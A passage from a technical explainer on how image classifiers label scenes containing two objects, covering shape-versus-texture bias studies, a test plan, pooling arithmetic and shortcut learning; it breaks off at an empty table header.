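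The same paper suggests a likely cause: a detector's features mix an object with its surroundings. One detector labelled a partly visible cat "zebra". Blanking everything outside the cat's bounding box didn't change the label, but also blanking the pixels inside the box that weren't part of the cat changed it to "cat". When the researchers then added random noise outside the box, the label became "dog".

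The pasting may also be partly to blame, because a cut-out has abrupt edges that don't occur in photographs. The evidence for this is indirect, since it comes from training. *Cut, Paste and Learn* (2017) reports that detectors improved by 8 points of average precision, a standard accuracy score, when the training set showed each pasted scene with several kinds of edge blending instead of none. *A High-Resolution Dataset for Instance Detection with Multi-View Instance Capture* (2023) likewise found plain pasting the worst method and a mixture of four methods the best. A network that picks up on paste edges in training could well react to them in a test. A tester can check this by blending the same picture in two ways and comparing the labels.

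Detectors have improved since 2018, but unusual scenes still cause errors even when nothing has been pasted into the picture. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) used photographs from MS COCO, as Rosenfeld and colleagues had, and selected objects that were unexpectedly present or unexpectedly missing. They found that 18 models that handle both text and pictures, as well as two detectors, performed significantly worse in these cases. The running example, a child in a cowboy hat, is a plausible sight, so this problem should affect it less than an elephant beside a sofa.

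### Style transfer and the texture claim

Pasting can't create cue conflicts such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Geirhos and Michaelis instead used style transfer to make 1,280 images, including the cat in the first section. They combined 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds (ten for each of 16 categories, such as cat, car and bottle) with 48 pictures of textures (three per category). The animal textures were skin or fur, and the bottle textures were many bottles together. Each pairing of a shape category with a texture category produced five images. The analysis left out the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category.

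Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. The researchers converted the networks' ImageNet classes to the same 16 categories and calculated

shape bias = *n*ₛ / (*n*ₛ + *n*ₜ)

where *n*ₛ is the number of images labelled with the shape's category and *n*ₜ the number labelled with the texture's. Answers that match neither drop out. People scored 95.9 percent, AlexNet 42.9, GoogLeNet 31.2, ResNet-50 22.1 and VGG-16 17.2. The four networks are all convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters across the whole picture.

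People had been told there was no right answer. A second group, told to ignore the shapes and name the textures, still often named the shapes. In *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022) showed some of the images to children aged 4 to 15 and to adults, and shape bias was between about 88 and 97 percent at every age. All the networks they tested had a much lower shape bias, including one trained on 3.6 billion images.

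### How the measurement depends on the images

To test whether the textured backgrounds explained the low scores, Wolff and Wolff edited the test images and left an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 unchanged. The first two columns of figures in the table give their results, in percent. The last two, calculated from these by multiplication, give the share of all images that the network labelled by shape or by texture.

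| Version of the images | Shape bias | Labelled by shape or texture | Labelled by shape | Labelled by texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.4 | 65.8 | 14.1 | 51.7 |
| Landscape as background | 55.2 | 58.8 | 32.5 | 26.3 |
| White background | 66.3 | 66.3 | 44.0 | 22.3 |
| White background, object at half size | 87.7 | 57.1 | 50.1 | 7.0 |
| White background, object at quarter size | 89.1 | 42.7 | 38.0 | 4.7 |

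Masking the background in white turned a strong preference for texture into a preference for shape. Shrinking the object strengthened the preference for shape, probably because halving an object's width halves the length of its outline but leaves only a quarter of its textured area. The white mask also favors shape by making the outline stand out. The landscape background reduces that advantage, and with it the network was close to evenly split between shape and texture. I read these results as evidence that the network has no single level of shape bias, rather than that 66 or 88 percent is the true one. In a separate experiment with pairs of simple synthetic features, Wolff and Wolff also found that the amount of each feature in the picture matters.

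A weakness of the formula is that shape bias can rise even when the network recognizes fewer shapes. In the last two rows, shape bias rises slightly as the object shrinks from half to quarter size, although the share of images in which the network names the shape falls from 50 to 38 percent. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection with a simpler example, in which a network that identifies 8 percent of shapes and 2 percent of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80 and 20 percent.

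They also found that many of the original images are hard to interpret. In their study of 88 people, agreement about the shape was 0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but agreement about the texture was only 0.29. The high human shape bias may therefore come partly from people failing to recognise the texture. Another problem is that limiting the answers to a few categories can change a network's answer. If its first guess is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", a list without rabbits makes the answer "cat". Across many CNNs, the networks identified an average of 20 percent of shapes with the restricted list and 4 percent with all of ImageNet's classes.

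Kim and colleagues built a replacement called REFINED-BIAS. It has 6,000 images from ten classes that people recognize by shape, such as hourglass, and ten that they recognize by texture, such as brain coral. For each cue, the score is the average of 1/*r* over the images, where *r* is the rank of the correct class among all the network's classes, so second place earns 1/2. Texture preference is the texture score divided by the sum of both scores. It was 0.49 for a ResNet-50, compared with 0.77 on the older images. People agree far more about the new images, at 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. But the test mainly measures how well a network can use each cue on its own, and the classes differ between the two cues, so it is less direct evidence about which cue a network follows when both are in one picture.

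Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, add that the texture pictures contain colours and pieces of shape, and that the icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which could have steered them towards shape. The children in the study by Huber and colleagues also pointed to icons, so their results don't rule this out. Burgert and colleagues take ordinary pictures without conflicting cues, weaken one kind of information, and measure how much of the original accuracy is left. Cutting a picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupts the overall shape, while a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel. A smoothing filter weakens texture, and greyscale removes colour. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from written names instead of icons. The table shows the percentage of the original accuracy retained.

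| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mostly on local shape. The comparison is slightly uneven because, by their own measures, smoothing leaves about 52 percent of the texture in a picture, while the finer shuffle leaves about 18 percent of the shape. Some of the ResNet-50's 79.5 percent could therefore come from the remaining texture. Shuffling also creates new edges between the pieces, which they acknowledge as a possible artefact. Even if a network depends on local shape in ordinary pictures, it can still classify by texture when the two conflict.

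The original result holds up. Wolff and Wolff's unedited images gave nearly the same figure for ResNet-50 as the 2018 study, and people and networks do respond very differently to those images. But the general claim that ImageNet-trained CNNs prefer texture to shape doesn't hold, because the preference reverses when the same objects appear on a white background. The title of the paper by Burgert and colleagues is too strong in the other direction. They mainly reject the idea that CNNs are texture-biased by nature, and Geirhos and Michaelis had already attributed the bias to the training data.

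### A test plan for the child and the hat

As the texture dispute shows, a finding that a network labels two-object images "hat" 70 percent of the time is hard to interpret without knowing the objects' sizes, positions and backgrounds. The plan below varies each of these separately. Its image counts are suggestions.

The tester gathers about 130 photographs of bareheaded children and 130 of cowboy hats, none from the training set, and pairs each child with one hat. The test uses the first 100 pairs in which the network recognises each object on its own. Every pair appears in every pasted condition. In the reference condition, the child wears the hat in the centre of a plain room, and two people confirm that they can recognise both objects.

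| Condition | Images | Compare with | Effect measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child alone in the plain room | 100 | Reference | Adding the hat |
| Hat alone in the plain room | 100 | Reference | Adding the child |
| Child wearing the hat (reference) | 100 | | |
| Child with a grey patch in the outline of the hat | 100 | Child alone | Covering part of the head |
| Reference with different edge blending | 100 | Reference | Paste edges |
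| Hat with half the area | 100 | Reference | Smaller hat |
| Hat with twice the area | 100 | Reference | Larger hat |
| Child in the centre, hat near the edge | 100 | Hat in the centre | Position |
| Hat in the centre, child near the edge | 100 | Child in the centre | Position |
| Reference on a ranch | 100 | Classroom | Background |
| Reference in a classroom | 100 | Ranch | Background |
| Real photographs of children in cowboy hats | 100 | Reference | Pasted against real pictures |

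This makes 1,200 images. The grey patch is needed because a hat both adds evidence for "cowboy hat" and hides some of the evidence for "child". If the patch alone lowers the "child" score a good deal, part of the hat's advantage comes from what it covers. When the hat changes size, its brim should stay at the same height on the forehead so that it hides about the same amount of the face. In the two position conditions, the objects swap places but keep their sizes.

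For each condition, the tester should report how many pictures got "cowboy hat", "child" and any other label. Suppose the counts are 70, 25 and 5 in the reference condition and 50, 42 and 8 with the smaller hat. The hat's share of the "cowboy hat" and "child" answers then falls from 74 to 54 percent. The counts show that "child" answers increased, which the shares alone wouldn't prove.

With 100 images, a share near one half has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and reducing that to 5 takes 400 images. The tester can usually detect smaller effects with the logit gap, by subtracting each pair's gap in the reference condition from its gap in the new condition and averaging the 100 differences. This largely cancels out differences between one child and another.

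The real photographs show other children and other hats, so they can't be paired this way and give only a rough check. If the network labels them "cowboy hat" much more often than it does the reference images, the tester should look in the photographs for things that the pasted pictures lack, such as boots, a holster or a horse.

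## How a network combines evidence for two classes into one label

Enlarging the hat in a picture can change a network's label from "child" to "cowboy hat". In many networks, much of the reason is how the network computes the logits from its last grid of features.

A convolutional network keeps its features in a grid that roughly follows the layout of the picture. For a 224-by-224-pixel picture, ResNet-50's final grid has seven rows of seven cells. Each cell holds 2,048 features, computed from the part of the picture around it. Global average pooling averages each feature over the 49 cells, and the last layer turns the 2,048 averages into logits.

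### The logit as an average over positions

Let *h*ⱼ(*i*) be the value of feature *j* in cell *i*, and let *N* be the number of cells. The pooled feature is

*f*ⱼ = (*h*ⱼ(1) + *h*ⱼ(2) + … + *h*ⱼ(*N*)) / *N*

As before, the picture's logit *z*ₖ for class *k* is the weighted sum of these features plus the constant *b*ₖ. Now apply the same last layer to a single cell, without any averaging:

*z*ₖ(*i*) = *w*ₖ₁*h*₁(*i*) + *w*ₖ₂*h*₂(*i*) + … + *b*ₖ

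The weights are the same in every cell, so averaging these cell logits turns each *h*ⱼ(*i*) into *f*ⱼ and leaves the weights alone. The average of *N* copies of *b*ₖ is just *b*ₖ. Therefore

*z*ₖ = (*z*ₖ(1) + *z*ₖ(2) + … + *z*ₖ(*N*)) / *N*

In a network that has average pooling followed by a single linear layer, the picture's logit for a class is exactly the average of that class's logits across all positions.

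*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) uses a version of this identity to map where the evidence for a chosen class lies. For one photograph labelled "dome", the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part of the building, while the map for "palace", a competing label, highlighted the flat lower part.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a child in a cowboy hat fills part of a 7 × 7 grid. Twenty cells on the child give "child" a logit of 6 and "cowboy hat" a logit of 1. Six cells on the hat give "child" 0 and "cowboy hat" 14. The other 23 cells give both classes 0. The averages are

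child: (20 × 6) / 49 = 2.45

hat: (20 × 1 + 6 × 14) / 49 = 2.12

A softmax over these two classes gives "child" a probability of 0.58, so the network chooses that label. If the hat grows to nine cells and the child shrinks to 17, the averages become 2.08 for "child" and 2.92 for "cowboy hat", and the label changes to "cowboy hat" with a probability of 0.70.

Each child cell favours "child" by 5 points and each hat cell favours "cowboy hat" by 14, so the hat needs a little over a third as many cells as the child to win. With 19 child cells and seven hat cells, the hat is just ahead, at 0.52. Moving a single cell from the child to the hat is therefore enough to change the label, and a slightly different camera angle could do that. The difference between a hat cell's 14 points and a child cell's 6 would depend on what the network learned in training.

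The blank cells favour neither class, but they shrink the gap between the averages. Without them, the first picture would give "child" a probability of 0.65 instead of 0.58. So a wide shot can produce a less decisive probability than a close-up, even if the child and the hat provide the same evidence.

Other ways of combining the cells give different answers:

| Rule | Child 20 cells, hat 6 | Child 17 cells, hat 9 |
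|---|---|---|
| Average the logits | "child", 0.58 | "cowboy hat", 0.70 |
| Take the largest logit for each class | "cowboy hat", 0.9997 | "cowboy hat", 0.9997 |
| Apply softmax in each cell, then average | "child", 0.64 | "child", 0.58 |

With the maximum, the comparison is 14 against 6 in both pictures, and the label would be "hat" even if the hat covered only one cell. Applying softmax first gives the label to the larger object instead, because no cell can contribute more than a probability of 1, so the hat's very high scores add little more than moderate scores would.

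Taking the maximum keeps small objects from being averaged away, but it also makes the label depend on very few cells. If one cell showing straw happened to give "dog" a logit of 15, "dog" would win under the maximum, while under the average that cell would add only 0.31 to the "dog" logit. *Multi-resolution Outlier Pooling for Sorghum Classification* (2021) points out that when a picture has several small instances of the object of interest, averaging gives them too little weight and the maximum counts only one.

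Some pooling rules give a result between the average and the maximum of the cells' logits. One is LogAvgExp, the logarithm of the average of the logits' exponentials. *LogAvgExp Provides a Principled and Performant Global Pooling Operator* (2021) treats each cell's logit as the log-odds that something is present there. In the first picture, LogAvgExp gives 5.1 for "child" and 11.9 for "cowboy hat". Both are much closer to the maximum than to the average, because exponentials give the highest logits the most weight.

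The table overstates the practical difference because it applies both rules to the same scores, whereas a network trained with the maximum would learn different weights. Zhou and colleagues trained GoogLeNet both ways, taking the maximum or the average of each feature before the last layer. The error rates on ImageNet were nearly equal, at 35.6 percent with the maximum and 35.0 percent with the average. The average was somewhat better for locating objects. Zhou and colleagues explain that responding to every distinctive part of an object raises the average, while only the strongest response affects the maximum. These results cover ImageNet as a whole, so the two versions could still differ on pictures of a small hat and a large child.

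### What the cells contain

*Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (Karjauv, 2026) applies the last layer of five ImageNet networks to each cell and records the class with the highest logit there, which requires no retraining. For the invented picture above, this method would give "child" in 20 cells and "cowboy hat" in six, although the network labels the picture only "child".

Karjauv's first test used ImageNet's validation pictures, with boxes marking the objects of the labelled class. The second used ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. ImageNet-A has no boxes, so a detection there can come from any cell. All figures in the table are percentages.

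| Network | ImageNet: label correct | ImageNet: class found in the box | ImageNet: box cells correct | ImageNet-A: label correct | ImageNet-A: class in top five | ImageNet-A: class found in any cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 78.4 | 93.7 | 44.0 | 3.8 | 16.6 | 30.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.3 | 94.3 | 33.7 | 7.2 | 24.8 | 38.9 |
| ConvNeXt | 83.7 | 94.7 | 58.3 | 17.9 | 43.9 | 51.9 |
| Swin | 83.1 | 94.2 | 75.2 | 18.0 | 42.9 | 51.1 |
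| MaxViT | 84.7 | 94.8 | 77.3 | 23.3 | 49.2 | 56.9 |

For every network, the readout found the labelled class inside the box in over 90 percent of the ordinary ImageNet pictures. This test was lenient because one correct cell was enough to count. In ResNet-50, only a third of the cells touching a box gave the labelled class. Top-5 accuracy, the share of pictures whose labelled class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes, was slightly higher than the detection rate in all five networks, but the readout also shows where the evidence is.

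Karjauv also checked the readout against the ReaL labels of Beyer and colleagues, which can include several classes per picture. Between 89.7 and 92.0 percent of these labels appeared in at least one cell, while the networks' single answers matched a ReaL label in 84.7 to 88.5 percent of pictures. The first figure was 1.2 to 7.1 points higher than the second, depending on the network. Karjauv takes this as evidence that averaging suppresses valid labels. The comparison favors the grid, which can give up to 49 answers with no penalty for wrong ones. Most ReaL pictures also have just one label, so many of the recovered labels are not those of second objects. However, a single answer can't recover both labels for a picture such as a child in a hat, and the grid can.

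The ImageNet-A results are stronger evidence that averaging hides information in individual cells. MaxViT labelled 23.3 percent of the pictures correctly, but the right class had the highest logit in at least one cell in 56.9 percent. It was among the network's top five guesses for only 49.2 percent. The other four networks show the same pattern. Averaging could easily hide a small object, because two cells with a logit of 14 each add only 0.57 to the picture's logit, and a large background can outweigh that. But a correct cell among many wrong ones isn't yet a usable answer, because someone who doesn't already know the class can't tell which cell to trust.

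Some detections come from the setting rather than the object. After Karjauv covered the boxed objects in the ordinary ImageNet pictures, 25 to 38 percent of the pictures still had at least one background cell where the labelled class ranked first. For "bearskin", the tall fur hat of ceremonial guards, the figure was 98 percent with MaxViT and 96 percent with Swin. Military uniforms seem to trigger the label. Tsipras and colleagues suspected that networks treat a uniform as evidence for "pickelhaube", and this result supports them, although it concerns a different hat and single cells rather than the final label.

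### Learning two classes from one label

The networks in these tests learned from pictures with one label each, even when other objects were visible. To study the effect of such training, Karjauv generated pictures containing three to five different geometric symbols from a set of 20, and labeled each picture with the class of one randomly chosen symbol in it. Karjauv then trained a ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer from random weights on 500,000 of these pictures.

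Both networks matched the chosen label in about 26 percent of the test pictures. That is what a network would score by always naming one of the visible symbols:

(1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) / 3 = 26.1%

Nothing in the picture indicates which symbol the generator chose, so no network could reliably do better. Local recognition was much more accurate. In the ResNet-18, 94 percent of the cells that touched a symbol gave the class of a symbol in that cell. The transformer reached 63 percent, but this fell to 35.5 percent with further training, and Karjauv warns against ranking the two designs on this basis. A network that scored 26 percent here could be almost perfect if any valid label counted as correct.

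The training rule explains how a network can learn both classes from labels that name only one. As *The Z-loss* (2016) sets out, the slope of the standard training loss is *p* − 1 for the logit of the stored class and *p* for the logit of any other class, where *p* is that class's current probability. Training moves each logit against its slope. If half of all similar pictures of children in hats have the label "child" and half have "cowboy hat", the average slope for "child" is

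½(*p* − 1) + ½*p* = *p* − ½

The upward and downward pushes cancel when *p* is one half, so the network learns to split its probability evenly between the two classes. It can produce this split even while keeping strong evidence for both classes in the grid. If nearly all pictures that fit both classes are labeled "cowboy hat", the pushes cancel only when the probability of "child" is close to zero.

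A test on real photographs gave weaker support. Karjauv took ten existing networks, trained on various tasks, and trained a new last layer for each on MS-COCO pictures, using one randomly chosen label per picture. About 60 percent of the pictures contained more than one class. With DINOv2, a network trained without labels, the readout found the chosen object in 93.5 percent of the test pictures. But when Karjauv covered the object, its class still scored highest somewhere outside the object in 77.1 percent of the pictures, so high detection rates in this test don't show that the evidence came from the object itself.

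### When a cell is not a place

The average is easiest to interpret when each cell depends on a small, separate part of the picture. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced BagNets, which come close to this by scoring small, overlapping squares independently and averaging the results. With squares of 33 × 33 pixels, the correct class was among the top five guesses for 87.6 percent of ImageNet pictures. The arrangement of the parts doesn't affect the score, so a picture of five loose wheels would give such a network more evidence for a bicycle than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle would. One BagNet labelled a picture of a cleaver "Granny Smith", apparently because the edges of some green cucumber looked like apple.

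In most networks the cells' receptive fields overlap far more. A cell's receptive field is the region of the picture that can affect it, and it grows with every layer. The project page *receptive field* lists a width of 483 pixels for ResNet-50, with the centres of neighbouring cells 32 pixels apart. In a 224-pixel picture, the whole image can therefore affect even a corner cell.

In practice, the pixels near the centre of the field matter most. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that pixels' influence follows a bell curve and that the effective field takes up only a fraction of the theoretical one. Brendel and Bethge measured the overlap differently, by covering several separate squares one at a time and then all together. If the parts contribute independently, the separate changes in the logit add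 up to the joint change. The changes roughly added up in VGG-16 when the squares were more than about 30 pixels apart, but less so in deeper, more accurate networks.

The overlap can mislead a tester who covers one of two objects. In a photograph of a garden spider, ResNet-50's cells on the spider gave "garden spider" and those on the web gave "spider web". When Karjauv covered the spider with a solid patch, some of the web cells changed to "garden spider". The patch caused this change, although a tester might conclude that the web was standing in for the missing spider. When an image generator removed the spider instead, the web cells gave "spider web", and adding the patch to that picture changed some of them to "garden spider" again. This result comes from a single photograph, but it suggests that a grey patch in the outline of a cowboy hat may not be neutral either. A tester could compare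 it with a patch of another shape.

Transformers mix information from across the picture more thoroughly. They divide the picture into patches, and a step called attention lets every patch take in information from the others. In Karjauv's tests, Swin and MaxViT, which both use attention, predicted the labelled class in at least one background cell for about 90 percent of pictures. Covering the object reduced this to between 36 and 38 percent, so much of the evidence in the background cells had come from the object.

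Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, found the same spread with another measure. Many transformers classify from an extra set of features, the class token, which collects information from the patches. For pictures with one object marked by a box, Shi and colleagues checked whether the patch with features most similar to the class token lay inside the box. It did in 42.7 percent of pictures for a transformer and 68.4 percent for a ResNet, where they used the pooled features instead of a token. Covering the half of the transformer's patches most similar to the token barely affected accuracy, so the pixels there were mostly unnecessary.

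Shi and colleagues tested whether long-range attention was responsible by restricting every layer of a small transformer to attention within local windows. The most similar patch was then inside the box in 59.8 percent of pictures, up from 50.1 percent, but accuracy fell from 72.3 to 63.9 percent. Long-range attention helps the network classify pictures but makes the grid a less accurate guide to where things are in them.

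If a transformer has average pooling and a linear last layer, its logit is still exactly the average of its cell logits. But a cell's logits don't necessarily describe the object at that position. Cells on the wall behind the child may carry evidence for the child or the hat, so counting the cells that each object covers no longer predicts the label. When a transformer classifies from a class token, the cell scores don't average to its logits, although Karjauv's readout still found the labelled class in the box in 90.8 percent of pictures for one such network.

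The identity also fails when several nonlinear layers replace the single last layer. When Karjauv made this change in a ResNet-18, accuracy rose from 70.5 to 71.4 percent, but the share of box cells giving the labelled class fell from 52.8 to 16.3 percent. The new layers may respond to combinations of cues that come together only after pooling, such as a face from one cell and a brim from another.

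### Two meanings of a probability near one half

In the first worked example, "child" won with only 0.58 although both objects were plainly there. A nearly blank picture can give the same result. If 16 cells give "child" a logit of 1 and every other score is 0, the averages are 0.33 for "child" and 0 for "cowboy hat". The gap between the averages is 0.33, as in the first example, so softmax again gives "child" a probability of 0.58. With many classes, a low combined probability for "child" and "cowboy hat" shows that most of the probability went to other classes, but a high one doesn't show that either object is clearly visible.

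A classifier can report a probability of one half either because it has strong evidence for both classes or because it has little evidence for either. Sharma and Bilgic (2016), in *Evidence-based uncertainty sampling for active learning*, separate these cases by adding up the evidence for each class before comparing the totals. In their example of a heart patient, one test may point strongly to disease and another strongly against it, or no test may point clearly either way.

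The same calculation works on the grid. In the picture with the child and the hat, the cells that favour "child" contribute 100/49, or 2.04, to the gap between the averages. The cells that favour "cowboy hat" contribute 84/49, or 1.71, in the other direction. The difference is 0.33 and the total is 3.76. In the nearly blank picture, the difference and the total are both 0.33. A large total with a small difference means strong evidence for the two classes nearly cancels.

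Strong evidence for both classes isn't always well founded. Across eight datasets, Sharma and Bilgic found that cases with conflicting evidence had less support in the training data than cases with too little evidence, and that the models' predictions varied more for the conflicting cases. Evidence may be weak because the picture is dark or blurred or, as *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes, because the network had too few relevant training examples. A clear photograph of an unfamiliar style of hat could therefore produce the same even split as a blurred photograph.

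A network can also learn to report the two situations separately. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Flexible Visual Recognition by Evidential Modeling of Confusion and Ignorance*, give each class its own score between 0 and 1 for how plausible it is. With only two classes, whose scores are *c* for "child" and *h* for "cowboy hat", their method works out as follows:

| Quantity | Formula | *c* = *h* = 0.95 | *c* = *h* = 0.05 |
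|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for "child" alone | *c*(1 − *h*) | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| Evidence for "cowboy hat" alone | *h*(1 − *c*) | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| Confusion (evidence for both) | *ch* | 0.9025 | 0.0025 |
| Ignorance (evidence for neither) | (1 − *c*)(1 − *h*) | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |

The scores are invented. The first two rows are the same in both cases, and comparing only those rows would give an even split. The last two rows show which kind of split each case is.

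High confusion still doesn't prove that two objects are present. Fan and colleagues consider pictures such as one of a husky, a single animal with features of both a dog and a wolf. The grid can help distinguish the two cases if each cell responds mainly to its own part of the picture, because the evidence for a child and a hat comes mostly from different cells, while the husky's dog and wolf features overlap. For a transformer, editing the picture is a safer test. If the network gives "child" a high probability when the hat is removed and "cowboy hat" a high probability when the child is removed, the even split came from two recognisable objects.

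## Which class's features win, and why

In the worked example of the child in the cowboy hat, we assumed that cells on the hat carry much stronger evidence than cells on the child. In a real network, training determines how much weight each feature gets, and the most reliable feature doesn't always get the most.

### How training divides the credit

Part of the reason lies in the training rule. For a picture whose stored label is class *k*, each training step raises the weight of feature *j* for that class in proportion to

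(1 − *p*ₖ) × *f*ⱼ

where *p*ₖ is the probability the network currently gives the class and *f*ⱼ is the value of the feature. A feature with a high value therefore gains weight faster. The steps also shrink as *p*ₖ approaches 1, so once the network is confident of the label, no feature gains much more.

Suppose every training picture of class A has two features, with values of 2 and 1, and no other class has either, so each feature predicts the label perfectly. If the weights start at zero, the first weight grows twice as fast as the second, and the first feature's contribution to the logit (its weight times its value) is four times as large. The network soon labels every training picture correctly and almost stops learning, with 80 percent of its evidence for class A coming from the first feature. If class B has a similar pair, a test picture that combines A's strong feature with B's weak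 one will get the label A.

Training doesn't correct the imbalance here, because the two features never indicate different classes in the training pictures. If they did, the network would make mistakes on some pictures, and further training could move weight to the more reliable feature. This is only a sketch, because a real network also learns the features themselves.

### Ten features in 45 pairs

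Wolff and Wolff used their drawings of paired features to test which features win. The ten features were three shapes (a square, a triangle and a plus sign), three textures (banded, blocky and wavy) and four coloured circles (blue, red, green and yellow). Each of the 45 possible pairs was a class. They split the classes into nine sets of five, so that every feature appeared exactly once in each set. On each set they trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, with 300 training images per class. They averaged the results over five training runs.

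Each network then labelled 100 test images of each of the 45 pairs. Five pairs were the network's own training classes. The other 40 combined features from two classes, so the label showed which feature the network had followed. A feature's preference score was the share of test images containing it that the networks assigned to its class.

The first factor was size, measured in pixels. Wolff and Wolff made one shape, one texture and one colour large, another of each small, and the remaining four features medium-sized. Networks preferred the large features most and the small ones least. The researchers then swapped the sizes of the large and small groups, which reversed the order of preference. This swap is the strongest part of the experiment, because a network that preferred a colour regardless of its size would have kept preferring it after it shrank. When all the features were the same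 size, networks showed no general preference for colour, shape or texture.

For the other three factors, Wolff and Wolff kept the pixel counts fixed and altered the blue circle:

- **Variation.** They changed the circle's hue at random from picture to picture. The wider the range of hues, the less the networks preferred the circle.
- **Overlap.** They moved the blue towards green. Preference fell for both colours, since each had become a poorer guide to its class.
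- **Absence.** They left the circle out of some of its class's training images. The more often it was missing, the less the networks preferred it.

All three effects were close to linear. Wolff and Wolff propose a formula that combines them, in which preference equals signal (the pixel count) minus noise (deviation, overlap and predictivity). For the minus sign to make sense, "predictivity" has to mean a lack of predictivity. The formula is more useful for showing whether each factor raises or lowers preference than for calculating preference, because its terms have no common unit and no fitted weights. A tester therefore can't use it to predict whether a large, variable feature will beat a small, uniform one.

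A small feature can win over a much larger one if it varies less. An experiment in Wolff and Wolff's appendix uses handwritten digits with one extra pixel, whose position gives away the digit. When other researchers first ran this test, removing the pixel cut a network's accuracy from 100 to 13 percent, barely better than guessing. Wolff and Wolff reproduced the failure and suspected that the digits lost because handwriting varies and the pixel doesn't. They retrained the network on only the digits closest to the average for their class. When the digits were within 5 percent of the average, the network could classify ordinary test digits fairly accurately without the pixel.

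### Easy features and reliable features

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, looked at how much information about each feature a network contains before training. Each picture showed a single object with one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They passed the pictures through networks with random weights, then trained a linear layer to identify each feature from the networks' activations. In both ResNet-50 and AlexNet, colour was the easiest to identify, followed by shape and then texture.

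The researchers then trained networks on labels that two features predicted equally well. When the features were shape and colour, colour was much easier to read from the trained network than shape. When they were shape and texture, shape was easier to read. In both cases, the same feature had also been easier to read before training. The other feature sometimes became harder to read than it had been in the untrained network, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

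Colour's win seems to contradict Wolff and Wolff's finding that networks have no bias towards colour. Size may explain the difference, because an object's colour fills its whole area while much of its shape is in the outline. The two studies also measured different things, and a feature that is easy to read inside a network doesn't necessarily determine the label. Neither result shows that colour wins in general.

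Another of Hermann and Lampinen's experiments tested whether a network relies more on an easy feature or a more reliable one, using strings of 32 zeros and ones instead of pictures. Half of each string contained an easy feature, which a single linear layer could extract. The other half contained a hard one, which depended on how several digits combined. The hard feature matched the label 90 percent of the time, but a small five-layer network relied more on the easy feature even when that feature matched the label only 80 percent of the time. This made the network less accurate than it could have been. The experiment used just 256 training examples, and a network with more data might have learned the hard feature better.

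Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate the two properties more carefully, defining predictivity as how reliably a feature indicates the label and availability as how easily a network can extract and use it. They generated data in which they could set each property independently, then compared networks with the statistically best classifier for the same data. The shortcut bias is a network's reliance on the more available feature minus the best classifier's reliance on it, on a scale from −1 to 1. This bias was larger in deeper networks, and larger in networks with nonlinear layers than in purely linear ones.

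They also derived a rule for a simplified nonlinear network with one very wide hidden layer. If feature 1 is the more available of the two, the network is more sensitive to it when

*a*₁*μ*₁ > *a*₂*μ*₂

Here *a* is the feature's availability, meaning the scale at which it enters the input. The number *μ* grows with predictivity and is 1.28 for a feature that is right 90 percent of the time and 0.84 for one that is right 80 percent of the time. The less reliable feature therefore wins if it is more than about 1.5 times (1.28/0.84) as available as the other. The derivation relies on several approximations and gives the direction of the bias but not its practical size. Under the same analysis, a linear network has no such bias, so the simple sum at the start of this section can't be the whole explanation.

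Hermann and colleagues then tested a ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape indicated the class. When each colour was right 90 percent of the time, the network relied more on the circle as its relative size increased. With the size ratio fixed at 4, the network was biased towards the circle even when the circle was less reliable than the square. This agrees with Wolff and Wolff's results and also shows that size can outweigh reliability.

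The effect also appears in more realistic pictures. In one test, a ResNet-18 learned to classify birds shown against land or water. The bird alone predicted the label 99 percent of the time, so the background could add little information. But as the background predicted the label more reliably in training, accuracy on birds against the "wrong" background fell far more than the best possible classifier's would have. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or taking away its colour all raised accuracy. A ranch or rodeo behind a child in a hat could influence a classifier in the same way.

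### Models trained on pictures and captions

CLIP and similar models learn from images paired with captions rather than from a fixed list of classes. An image encoder turns the picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder does the same for each candidate caption, such as "a photo of a child" and "a photo of a cowboy hat". The label is the caption whose numbers are most similar to the picture's. A training caption can mention both the child and the hat, so training doesn't force CLIP to choose between them as single labels do, but CLIP still tends to favor one object.

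In *CLIP Under the Microscope*, Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of size in computer-generated scenes built from 72 kinds of object. Some scenes had one large object and three small ones. The researchers compared the numbers for each scene with those for pictures of single objects and recorded the closest match. They did the same with photographs from MS-COCO, then compared the photographs with object names instead of pictures. The table shows the percentage of tests in which the closest match was the largest of the four objects. If size made no difference, it would be 25%.

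| Model | Generated scenes, matched to pictures | Photographs, matched to pictures | Photographs, matched to names |
|---|---|---|---|
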